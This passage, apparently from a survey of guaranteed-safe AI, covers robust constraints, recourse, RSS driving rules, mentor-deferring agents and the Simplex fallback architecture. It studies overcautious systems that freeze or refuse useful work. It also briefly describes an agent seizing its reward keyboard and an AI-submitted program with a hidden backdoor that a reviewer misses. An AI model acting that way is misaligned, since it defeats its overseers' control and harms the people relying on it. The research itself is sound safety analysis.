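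Designers can also build the set from records of what happened. Cheramin and colleagues do this because neither the box nor the budget captures correlations. Their initial set contains only the recorded scenarios and weighted averages of them. If one street is full of offices and another of flats, their peaks may never coincide in the records, and the set then excludes an evening when they do. Since such sets require a lot of computation, they replace them with boxes aligned to the main directions in which the data vary. If the designer keeps only a few of these directions and fixes the others at their midpoints, the plan becomes less conservative but also less robust. The records may also lack extreme events, such as a cold snap if they cover only five mild winters.

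Geng and Xie (2019) review methods that start from an acceptable probability of failure, ε, instead of an uncertainty set in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*. A chance constraint requires a plan to respect its limits with probability at least 1 − ε. They call a solution conservative if its probability of failure is far below ε or it costs far more than necessary. If the operator accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000, charging no cars is conservative by this definition.

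Such problems are hard to solve exactly, and the shortcuts can make solutions more cautious than the constraint requires. For example, an operator may want at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of 200 cables overloads. The usual shortcut is to limit each cable's chance to 1 in 2 million. If all the cables tend to overload on the same evenings, this is up to 200 times stricter than necessary. A chance constraint assumes a single fixed distribution. When designers know only that the distribution belongs to some set, they can require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in the set, which gives the same robust constraint that guaranteed-safe AI uses.

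Bertsimas and colleagues also tested three kinds of robust portfolio on ten assets with 300 months of past returns. They compared them with the exact solution, which had the lowest probability of loss for a given expected return. Compared with two of the three, the exact solution lowered the probability of loss by 2–3% at most. Budget portfolios tended to be more cautious. But when the researchers made the model slightly wrong by changing each past return at random by up to 2%, one of the robust methods always beat the exact solution, and the budget portfolios performed almost as before.

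All of these methods work best when harm is the sum of many small contributions. If an AI chooses one program to run and any program might be an attack, a budget of Γ = 1 already rules out every program.

### Waiting for an observation

A system can also postpone a decision until it knows more, which can give it more admissible actions without removing anything from the uncertainty set. In optimisation this is called recourse.

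Suppose a hospital ward has lost power. It can be reconnected through a left cable or a right cable, but one of them is damaged and would start a fire if used. In state L only the left cable is safe, and in state R only the right one is. The ward's batteries last an hour, after which doing nothing is also dangerous.

| Plan | State L | State R |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the left cable now | safe | fire |
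| Connect the right cable now | fire | safe |
| Do nothing | power runs out | power runs out |
| Test the cables, then connect the sound one | safe | safe |

If the operator must commit now, no plan is admissible. Averaging over the states doesn't help, because each cable has a 50% chance of starting a fire if the states are equally likely. A different rule for ranking actions, such as minimax regret, doesn't help either, because none of the first three plans is safe. The fourth plan is safe and restores the power. The uncertainty set contains both L and R throughout, so the operator loses no coverage.

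A fixed action has to be safe in every state. With recourse, the operator can take different actions in different states, so it is enough that every state has some safe action and that the operator can tell from an observation which one to take.

That observation must be safe. If the only way to test a cable is to switch it on, testing the wrong one starts a fire. The observation must also be reliable, because if the tester picks the wrong cable 1% of the time, the plan has a 1% chance of causing a fire in either state. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the operator could take two readings and connect a cable only if they agree. If the errors are independent, both readings are wrong 1 time in 10,000, which just meets the limit. The readings disagree about 2% of the time, and then the operator has to call an electrician. Damp in the tester could spoil both readings at once, and then the second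 would add almost nothing. The result must also arrive before the batteries run out.

Recourse can also help the grid operator who had no admissible commitment. Generation had to stay within 50 megawatts of demand, so no single commitment works if demand could be anywhere from 900 to 1,100. Suppose the operator gets a forecast an hour ahead that is never off by more than 30 megawatts, and has 100 megawatts of batteries that can respond within the hour. The operator can then commit to 950 and add between 0 and 100 once the forecast arrives, which works for every level of demand from 900 to 1,100. This plan requires the batteries and the forecast, and both have to work.

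Verifying such a plan is harder than verifying a single action, because a proof has to cover every response to every observation. If a controller gets one of two readings each hour, there are nearly 17 million possible sequences of readings in a day. Engineers therefore look for a property that they can check at one step and that carries over to the next.

Some uncertainty doesn't resolve in time. Watching a program for a week reveals nothing about a backdoor that opens only when an attacker sends the right message.

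### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a case of collapse that roboticists encountered in practice, the freezing-robot problem. A robot has to cross a crowded room without hitting anyone. Once the crowd becomes complicated enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

Most planners predicted each person's movement separately and then looked for a path that avoided everyone. A pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 3 metres of their starting point two seconds later. In a corridor 6 metres wide, the possible positions of one such person can block every path. Several researchers tried to solve this by predicting people's movements more accurately.

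In his thesis, Trautman argues that uncertainty about individual people has little to do with the problem. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there. It still can't get through if the gaps between them are only 50 centimetres wide. People cross such crowds because others make room for them, and a model that predicts each person separately leaves this out. Shrinking the range of predictions for each person therefore doesn't unfreeze the robot. The model has to represent how people's movements depend on the robot's.

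Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, explain how their joint model does this. They begin with a separate probability distribution over the path of each person and of the robot. They multiply these together, and then multiply the result by a penalty for every pair of paths that come too close at the same moment:

joint probability ∝ (product of the separate probabilities) × (product of the penalties)

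The penalty factor is close to 1 when two people are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they are in the same place, where α is between 0 and 1. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths for everyone, including itself, and takes the first step of its own path. It then observes the crowd again and repeats the calculation.

For example, suppose a pedestrian has a 90% chance of walking straight on and a 10% chance of stepping aside. If the robot also goes straight on, the separate model predicts a 90% chance of a collision, so the robot stays where it is. If α is 0.99, the joint model multiplies the weight of the collision by 0.01. The weights become 0.009 for a collision and 0.1 for stepping aside, so the joint model gives the pedestrian about a 92% chance of stepping aside, and the robot can go. But this probability is higher because of the penalty, not because of anything the pedestrian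 has done. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the prediction describes people's behaviour correctly, which is presumably untrue.

They tested it in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with between 5 and 30 people moving around. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd, and they collected 488 runs over about three months. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than twice as often as the basic joint model, and more than three times as often as a version that also modelled where people were heading. That version did about as well as a human operator at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

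These are good results for a real crowd, with some qualifications. A member of the team had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. People in denser crowds hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the team made it bulkier and gave it a sun hat to help people see it and make room for it.

The joint model also offers no guarantee. A worst-case verifier would have to include a pedestrian who is looking at a phone and never steps aside, and the robot would freeze again. But a robot that can stop quickly doesn't need to know in advance whether people will make room. It can move slowly towards a gap, go through if the gap opens, and stop if it doesn't. Combining the joint model with recourse in this way keeps the inattentive pedestrian in the uncertainty set without freezing the robot, as long as stopping in the middle of a crowd is safe.

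### Reasonable worst cases on the road

Self-driving cars can't rely on going slowly and stopping whenever someone might do something dangerous. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) first define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it at any future time. A car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars all around it has no such action, because any of them could swerve into it. They write that avoiding this situation altogether "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

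Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is based on the legal duty of care. The car has to allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes but not for everything that is physically possible. They worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye and wanted rules that match people's idea of careful driving, keep traffic moving, and allow a proof that a car follows them. For example, they reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if no one else would have to adjust. That cautious rule would block traffic for much the same reason that the robot froze.

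The rule for following another car shows how RSS works. Suppose the front car is travelling at speed v₁ and the rear car at v₂. The front car may brake at any rate up to B. The rear car takes time t to respond, and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, where b is less than B.

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as allowed and stops after v₁²/2B. The rear car first covers v₂t + ½at² while it responds. By then its speed is v₂ + at, so it needs a further (v₂ + at)²/2b to stop. If the cars are going to collide, they will have done so by the time both have stopped, so the initial gap has to make up the difference:

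safe distance = v₂t + ½at² + (v₂ + at)²/2b − v₁²/2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a journey of any length. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap must become too small before a collision can happen, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to respond. Each response therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. Engineers can check this property at one step, and it carries over to the next, so the risk doesn't compound over the journey.

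With several cars nearby, the system can calculate a limit on its acceleration for each one and obey the strictest. The authors warn that this approach depends on small details of the rules. If a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time, which would leave it no admissible action.

Others have checked parts of the theory. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that cars following the model don't collide with the car in front. It then translated the proven model into simulation code, with monitors that measure how closely the simulated cars match the model.

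The result depends heavily on B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), t is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b is 4 m/s². The last column below assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest braking by the front car (B) | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 1,650 |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | 1,130 |
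| No limit | 135 m | 770 |

If there is no limit on how hard the car in front can brake, the rear car has to treat it as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this doesn't allow a normal flow of traffic, and in the example it makes capacity about 40% lower than with B at 8, but the cars can still drive. The cars alongside cause the collapse into doing nothing, because no distance within a lane protects against a driver who may swerve at any moment.

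The shorter distances depend on an assumption that other drivers can break. If the rear car assumes that B is 6, it keeps 60 metres back. If the front car then brakes at 8 and the rear car does no more than the rules require, the rear car will hit the stationary front car at about 44 km/h. The assumption also fails if the front car hits a fallen tree, which would stop it faster than any brakes could.

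RSS also changes the safety specification. It guarantees that the car will never cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will never be in one. If a lorry swerves into the car and hurts a passenger, the guarantee has not been violated. There would be no accidents at all only if every road user kept to the rules and the assumptions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that regulators should set the parameters.

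The assumption is at least explicit and testable. If roadside cameras recorded 3 million emergency stops and none was harder than 8 m/s², regulators could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million emergency stops are harder than that, provided that future stops resemble the recorded ones. No comparable count is available for how people might use a chatbot's answers.

### Learned models

People wrote simple equations to model the cable, the substation and the following car. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how far similar methods have progressed with models that a system learns for itself. It is a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

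The nearest equivalent to a robust constraint is safe policy improvement. The system keeps a set of world models that are consistent with its data, and replaces its present policy only if the new one is at least as good under all of them. If no new policy passes this test, the system keeps its present one, so collapse here means that it stops improving. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that already does useful work, but it doesn't help a system that starts without an acceptable policy. According to Delgrange, these methods need a lot of data and don't scale beyond small problems. Methods that enforce safety during learning tend to need an accurate model of the dangers in advance, or else they also fail to scale.

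Estimating the error of a learned model is difficult too. Delgrange says that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data won't change, although a system that improves its policy will visit new places. In his example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, but the training data doesn't include the forklifts that use the shortcut. If the error estimate covers the whole building, it has to be large enough for the shortcut, and the robot may lose its certificate for the corridor as well. Delgrange wants local estimates that the system updates as it works, so that the verifier can reject the shortcut and still certify the corridor. The verifier could also request more data when the safety margin gets too small, which would be a form of recourse. The robot controller in *When World Models Lie* is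 a step toward this because it predicts the worst case under its current estimate of the model's error. But neither paper shows how to detect hazards that are missing from the data, such as the forklifts.

### What each method gives up

Recourse keeps full coverage if the observation is safe and perfectly reliable, because the final plan is safe in every state the designer started with. With an imperfect observation, the harm probability can still stay within the limit under every model if the set includes the ways the observation might be wrong. Hardware-enforced limits, such as the chargers' cap on simultaneous overrides, also keep coverage unless the hardware fails.

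The other methods give up some coverage, in exchange for assumptions of very different quality.

| Method | Assumption | How the guarantee can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of uncertainty | Deviations are independent and symmetric | A cold snap affects every home |
| Set built from past data | Future combinations resemble recorded ones | The records contain no cold winter |
| Chance constraint | The stated distribution is right, and a small risk is acceptable | The distribution changes |
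| Joint model of a crowd | People make room | Someone doesn't notice the robot |
| RSS | Other drivers behave within agreed limits | The car in front brakes harder |

Hardware could also replace some of these assumptions. If every car on a road had a device that stopped it from braking harder than 8 m/s², that part of RSS would depend on the device instead of on other drivers' restraint, though the case of the fallen tree would remain. Designers can sometimes shrink the set, then, by changing the world instead of learning more about it. This works for chargers and perhaps for cars, but it is much less promising for pedestrians and for people who ask an AI for advice.

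## Learning and asking for help when nothing is certified

A system that isn't allowed to act may never find out whether acting would have been safe. Suppose the substation scheduler can only switch on chargers in blocks of 250 and must meet the specification that counts only the heat from charging. If θ, the heat per unit of charging, could be as high as 5, even one block might break the limit, so the scheduler charges no cars.

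With no cars charging, this heat is 0 whatever θ is. The thermometer therefore gives the same reading under every model in the set, so the odds between the models never change and the uncertainty set never shrinks. If θ is really 1, measuring the heat to within 0.05 units on a single night of charging would put θ between 0.8 and 1.2, and the scheduler could then charge three blocks.

Other kinds of uncertainty shrink while the system does nothing. The thermometer measures background heat every night, whether or not any cars are charging, so a winter of readings could reduce the uncertainty about it. If all heat counts, the scheduler could then charge more cars. Records from another district that already charges its cars could also narrow the range for θ. Inaction perpetuates itself only when no such data exist and no admissible action is informative. If the scheduler could switch on chargers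 one at a time, it could start with 200 cars, which stay within the limit even if θ is 5. The same measurement would then let it charge 800.

### Learning without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied a system that sees a new situation in each round and either commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in one familiar situation, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

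The paper proves that caution is necessary, because a system that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. It also proves that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1, and every situation is 1,000 units from the familiar one. Committing either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time, and the system can't tell which without committing. If it never commits, it gives up 1,000 in the first case. If it commits even once, it loses at least 999 in the second. When the two cases are equally likely, either approach falls short of the best choice by about 500 or more on average.

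When most situations are less extreme, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can learn without help. It divides the area around the familiar situation into small cells and commits in each cell until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. Beyond a certain distance, it always abstains. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average shortfall per round tends to 0 as the number of rounds grows.

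The algorithm doesn't satisfy a robust constraint, though. With a million rounds, it tests situations up to about 14 units away, where a single mistake could cause a loss of about 14 if L is 1. Accepting such errors in order to learn suits a system whose mistakes are serious but repairable. A guaranteed-safe system couldn't test a block of chargers this way if they might burn out the transformer.

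### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

A mentor, meaning a trusted human or policy that can take over a decision, offers another way out. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that uses one. The agent starts with a list of possible world models and a list of possible models of the mentor, and assigns a prior probability to each. At every step it does the following:

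1. It ranks the world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1.
2. It values each policy by the future reward it would earn under the worst of these models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks the policy with the highest value.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn.
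4. If the mentor would earn more than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

Suppose three world models have posteriors of 90%, 7% and 3%. With β at 0.95, the agent keeps the first two. A bold policy would earn 0.8 under the first and 0.1 under the second, while a careful one would earn 0.5 under both, so the agent picks the careful one. With β at 0.85, it would keep only the first model and pick the bold policy. If the agent has picked the careful policy and calculates that the mentor would earn 0.7, it defers when the random amount is below 0.2. If that amount is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers 10% of the time.

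The mentor sometimes takes actions the agent would have rejected, and the agent sees what happens. If an engineer switches on the block of 250 chargers, the scheduler gets the measurement it could never have obtained by itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring tends to 0. The proof requires the true world model and the mentor's true policy to be on the lists, and every reward the agent actually receives to be above some positive minimum. It doesn't require the world to reset after a mistake or ever return to the same state. But Cohen and Hutter give no estimate of how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and they say regret bounds are impossible in such general environments because some actions lead into traps. The calculations are also far too large for any real computer unless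 the list of models is very simple.

### Unprecedented events

Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program can recognise within given limits on time and memory. If the agent's list contains every world model within related limits, and β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause the event for the first time. Nobody has to define the event or know that it is dangerous.

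The proof relies on the same kind of theory that made the guardrail reject charging 412 cars, in this case a copy of the true model that gives zero reward forever once the event happens. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore picks something else, or defers if every action has a value of 0. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

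1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the copy's prior divided by w. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in a hundred, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can help, because the posterior at the end becomes the new prior, and the true model may by then have a much higher probability.

The theorem covers only the action that immediately causes the event. Cohen notes in a forum post (michaelcohen, 2020) that "taking an action that eventually causes the event" is a separate event, which may be harder to recognise and so fall outside the theorem. For example, a program might open a backdoor that an attacker uses a month later.

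### Does a safe β leave anything to do?

Cohen says in the post that he isn't sure how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for people to be confident in its safety. In a comment there, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worries that the agent might always defer at that level and so be useless.

The agent can't defer forever, because the probability of deferring tends to 0 for any β below 1. But the safety theorem implies that the wait could be very long. The event "the agent reaches its thousandth step" has never happened before, a program can easily recognise it, and no action can prevent it. The agent can avoid causing it only by letting the mentor take that step. The same is true of every other step whose number is simple enough to state. Suppose a theory's prior halves with each extra bit of length, and the designers choose β to guard against any catastrophe that takes 40 bits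 to describe. Forty bits are enough to number about a trillion steps, so the agent would probably defer at any given one of them. At one step per second, a trillion steps would take about 35,000 years.

Cohen and Hutter mention that the proof also works for a list built around a narrower set of events, so designers could leave out events defined by the clock. The designers would then have to decide which kinds of novelty matter, and the method was attractive because it seemed to spare them that decision. The agent would still refuse to charge exactly 412 cars until the mentor had done it.

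Cohen's best reply is that avoiding some dangers takes much less pessimism. Suppose an agent has two theories about its reward, which depends either on whether its operators are satisfied or on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. Under the second theory, seizing the keyboard would bring high reward. An agent that keeps both theories expects this to displease the operators, so the worst-case value of seizing the keyboard is low. Both theories are fairly probable, so a moderate β is enough. This is an advantage over an agent that acts only on the theory it finds most probable, but it protects only against dangers that a fairly probable theory already predicts.

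### Can the agent do better than its mentor?

If the agent only matched the mentor, it would have little advantage over a system that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter prove that it can do better in a toy example. A mentor flips a fair coin, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, which averages 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

They also prove that as β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent never does anything the mentor would never do, provided that a program can recognise such actions within the limits. A very pessimistic agent can therefore choose better among the mentor's actions, but it can't add to them. This could be a useful improvement on an engineer who sometimes charges 300 cars and sometimes 600. It wouldn't help if balancing the grid required a method that no engineer would ever try.

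For more complicated tasks, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often fail to exploit patterns that their observations make 99% certain, and that an agent with a β of 0.99 would exploit them. That is plausible, but the safety theorem required a β far above 0.99 even in the simple example above, so the argument for usefulness and the proof of safety apply to very different agents.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

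Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take an approach that doesn't require a list of world models. At each step, the system sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole run. The system never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's choices. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the run minus its own. The aim is for this regret to tend to 0 as runs get longer, while the system asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

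To learn anything from the mentor, the system has to apply advice about one situation to others. The paper assumes that when the system uses the mentor's choice from a similar situation, the risk of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if a doctor has advised on a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, the same advice is probably almost as safe for a similar spot of 3.1 millimetres.

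Even with this assumption, limited help is not enough in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that an answer about one section doesn't help with any other. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The system has no advice for at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of getting through all of them safely is about 1 in 77,000.

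The system can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, such as "operate if the spot is wider than some threshold". The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method, which keeps the number of mistakes small, with a rule that limits how bad each mistake can be. The rule is to ask for help unless the mentor has already chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation.

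How much help the system needs depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. The regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T steps, and the share of decisions on which the system asks shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, these formulas give:

| Features | Regret | Share of decisions on which the system asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
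| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten features, the system asks for help most of the time and still performs badly. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take about 10⁴² steps. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle, but gives almost no practical assurance for a system whose situation takes many numbers to describe, such as a power grid.

The first paper considers only avoiding catastrophe, which a system could often do without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a system that must also earn rewards, in a world where its actions can permanently change what it can do later. The system's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help still tends to 0. The result still relies on the assumptions about similarity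 and learnable policies, and it still weakens sharply as features are added.

No such guarantee is possible without help or some other assumption. The 2025 paper shows this with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The system can't tell which is which from what it has seen, and it can't undo its choice.

### Experiments

In practice, a system also has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises experiments that he and his colleagues ran on this with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level.

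The two best methods for deciding when to ask for help were simple. In one, the agent asked when its preferred action had a low probability, and in the other, it asked at random moments during play. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask. This is a serious gap between the theorems and the experiments, because the theorems assume that the system can measure similarity perfectly. Asking at random moments worked only because running to the wall did no harm. If reaching the wall had been fatal, help would often have come too late.

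In another experiment, Plaut and his colleagues gave 12 language models 144 tasks with simulated software tools. The models had no mentor but could quit a task. With instructions on when to quit, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. So selective inaction can reduce helpfulness very little when most tasks are safe. However, another language model gave the scores, and Plaut acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of telling the model to be careful.

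### Slow, weak and uninformed mentors

All of these results for agents with mentors assume that help arrives immediately. The ward with two cables has an hour of battery power, so a mentor's answer is useful only if it comes within that hour. A self-driving car may need an answer within a second. Plaut accepts that people may respond too slowly, and suggests that the system do nothing or follow a fallback policy until they respond. An agent that can ask for help therefore still needs a default that is safe while it waits.

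Mentors also have limited time. If each system makes one decision a minute and asks for help with a tenth of them, and each answer takes a minute, one mentor can supervise at most ten systems. Plaut thinks people shouldn't deploy systems in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do it anyway.

A guarantee of low regret may not make a system safe if its mentor is careless. A mentor who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step will almost certainly cause one within 10,000 steps. A system that is certain to cause one would then have a regret close to 0, because regret is measured against the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better not to build the application.

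A mentor who is safe but not very skilled is less of a problem. The 2025 paper reports a 2019 result by Kosoy for a world with finitely many states and hypotheses. In that setting, the system eventually does as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, like the mentor who flips a coin. But if the mentor takes the best action only once in a million decisions, the system may need about a million demonstrations to see it.

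The hardest case is when the mentor knows no more than the system. If the system hands the decision to an electrician who can't tell which of the ward's cables is damaged, there will still be a fire half the time. Similarly, an engineer might read a program submitted by an AI, miss a hidden backdoor and run it. If the system learns to run such programs too, its regret is 0, because the mentor would have done the same. In guaranteed-safe terms, the mentor has added no coverage. The system has replaced a proof with a person's judgement and is only as safe as that judgement.

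Mentors are most helpful when they have information that the system lacks, or the authority to accept a small risk that the verifier can't. An engineer who has run similar transformers for years may be right to switch on the first block of chargers. The resulting measurement shrinks the uncertainty set, and the verifier can then certify later schedules without her. If she has no better grounds than the system, switching on the block is a gamble, but it may still be worth taking if the damage would be repairable.

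Matching the mentor can still be valuable. A scheduler that did as well as a good engineer at 10,000 substations, and rarely needed to ask for help, would be a great success. Being limited to the mentor's level matters more for tasks people most want advanced AI to do precisely because nobody can do them well. A chemist who doesn't know whether a new molecule is toxic would refuse to give it to patients, and a system that learned from her would refuse too.

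## What a safe default action has to satisfy

A safe default is easy to find for some systems. For others, simply stopping is one of the more dangerous things they can do.

### Five kinds of default

A system can refuse to produce one output and otherwise carry on. It can take no action, which leaves its last commands in force. It can shut down, so that it no longer controls anything. It can move to a safe state, which may require many further actions. Or it can hand control to a backup controller, a simpler program that engineers have verified separately.

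These options differ a great deal for the scheduler that charges cars through a substation and for a fast-moving car, but they hardly differ for a chatbot that only writes text, because in most of them the user gets no answer.

| | Chatbot | Charging scheduler | Car at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an output | Withholds one answer | Rejects a new schedule and keeps the old one | Rejects a lane change |
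| Take no action | Sends nothing | Cars already charging carry on | Steering and pedals stay as they were |
| Shut down | Nobody gets any answers | Chargers follow their factory settings | Nothing is steering |
| Reach a safe state | Ends with no task half done | Every charger is off | Stationary, away from traffic |
| Hand over to a backup | A person or a fixed message replies | A simple program caps each charger | A simple program brakes in lane |

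Suppose 600 cars are charging when the forecast gets worse and the verifier rejects every new schedule. If the scheduler takes no action, the cars keep charging. Shutting the scheduler down could be worse, if the chargers run at full power whenever they lose contact with it. To stop all the charging, the scheduler has to send 600 commands, and all of them have to arrive.

The operator of a whole grid has no comparable off switch. In the earlier example, generation had to stay within 50 megawatts of demand, so leaving it at 1,000 megawatts while demand climbs to 1,080 breaks that limit. Disconnecting every customer would protect the equipment but cause the blackout that the specification forbids.

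Even a chatbot's refusal can do harm. If someone writes that they have just swallowed a bottle of pills, a fixed message telling them to call an ambulance is a better default than silence. A chatbot that uses software tools can cause harm by stopping partway through a task, such as after deleting some files and before checking the copies. In Plaut's experiment with language models that could quit a task, the more detailed instructions told them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences for any of their possible next actions. This treats quitting as having no consequences, which is false when a model is halfway through moving someone's files.

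*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) compares robots with systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The foundation-model systems increasingly have layers of safety checks, but they typically lack a certified operating region and a verified fallback policy with a formal rule for switching to it.

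### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard design for such a switch, called the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Bubble Sort is slow but simple enough to verify, while a faster program is too complex. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A verified component then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less time than sorting it. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so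 the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still take over after the command. A decision module rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to take over, and otherwise accepts it.

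*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set R. From any state in R, the simple controller can keep the system in R for ever, and every state in R respects all the safety limits. With an uncertainty set U, the simple controller has to manage this under every model in U, and the switching rule becomes:

Allow a command only if the next state is in R under every model in U. Otherwise, use the simple controller.

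If the system starts in R, it never leaves. The rule allows only commands that lead to a state in R, and the simple controller keeps the system in R by definition. The proof makes no assumptions about the complex controller, which could be a neural network that nobody understands.

The decision module has to act before the system reaches a safety limit. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo compares switching at the limit to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. For many machines, engineers can find an ellipsoid, an oval region in the space of possible states, that the system never leaves under the simple controller. They look for the largest one that fits within the limits and have the module switch to the simple controller at its edge. Since the module checks the state only at intervals, it can switch a little earlier. A car at 15 m/s whose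 module runs ten times a second travels 1.5 metres between checks.

An ellipsoid may leave out states from which the simple controller could have recovered, which restricts the complex controller without making the system safer. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), how engineers describe the recoverable region limits how good the switching rule can be. Some designs avoid describing the whole region in advance by checking a complete sequence of commands while the system runs. They use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

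The simple controller can do less than the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that engineers deliberately limit its capability so that they can analyse it. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex software that performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

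For guaranteed-safe AI, this design greatly reduces what the verifier has to predict. It needs a model of the next control step and a proof that the backup works from the resulting state, but no prediction of what the main AI will do after that. Engineers also hope to replace the main AI without redoing the safety argument. The 2026 draft *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for doing so. The old safety argument would clearly not carry over if, for example, engineers had tested the backup only in states that the old AI tended to visit.

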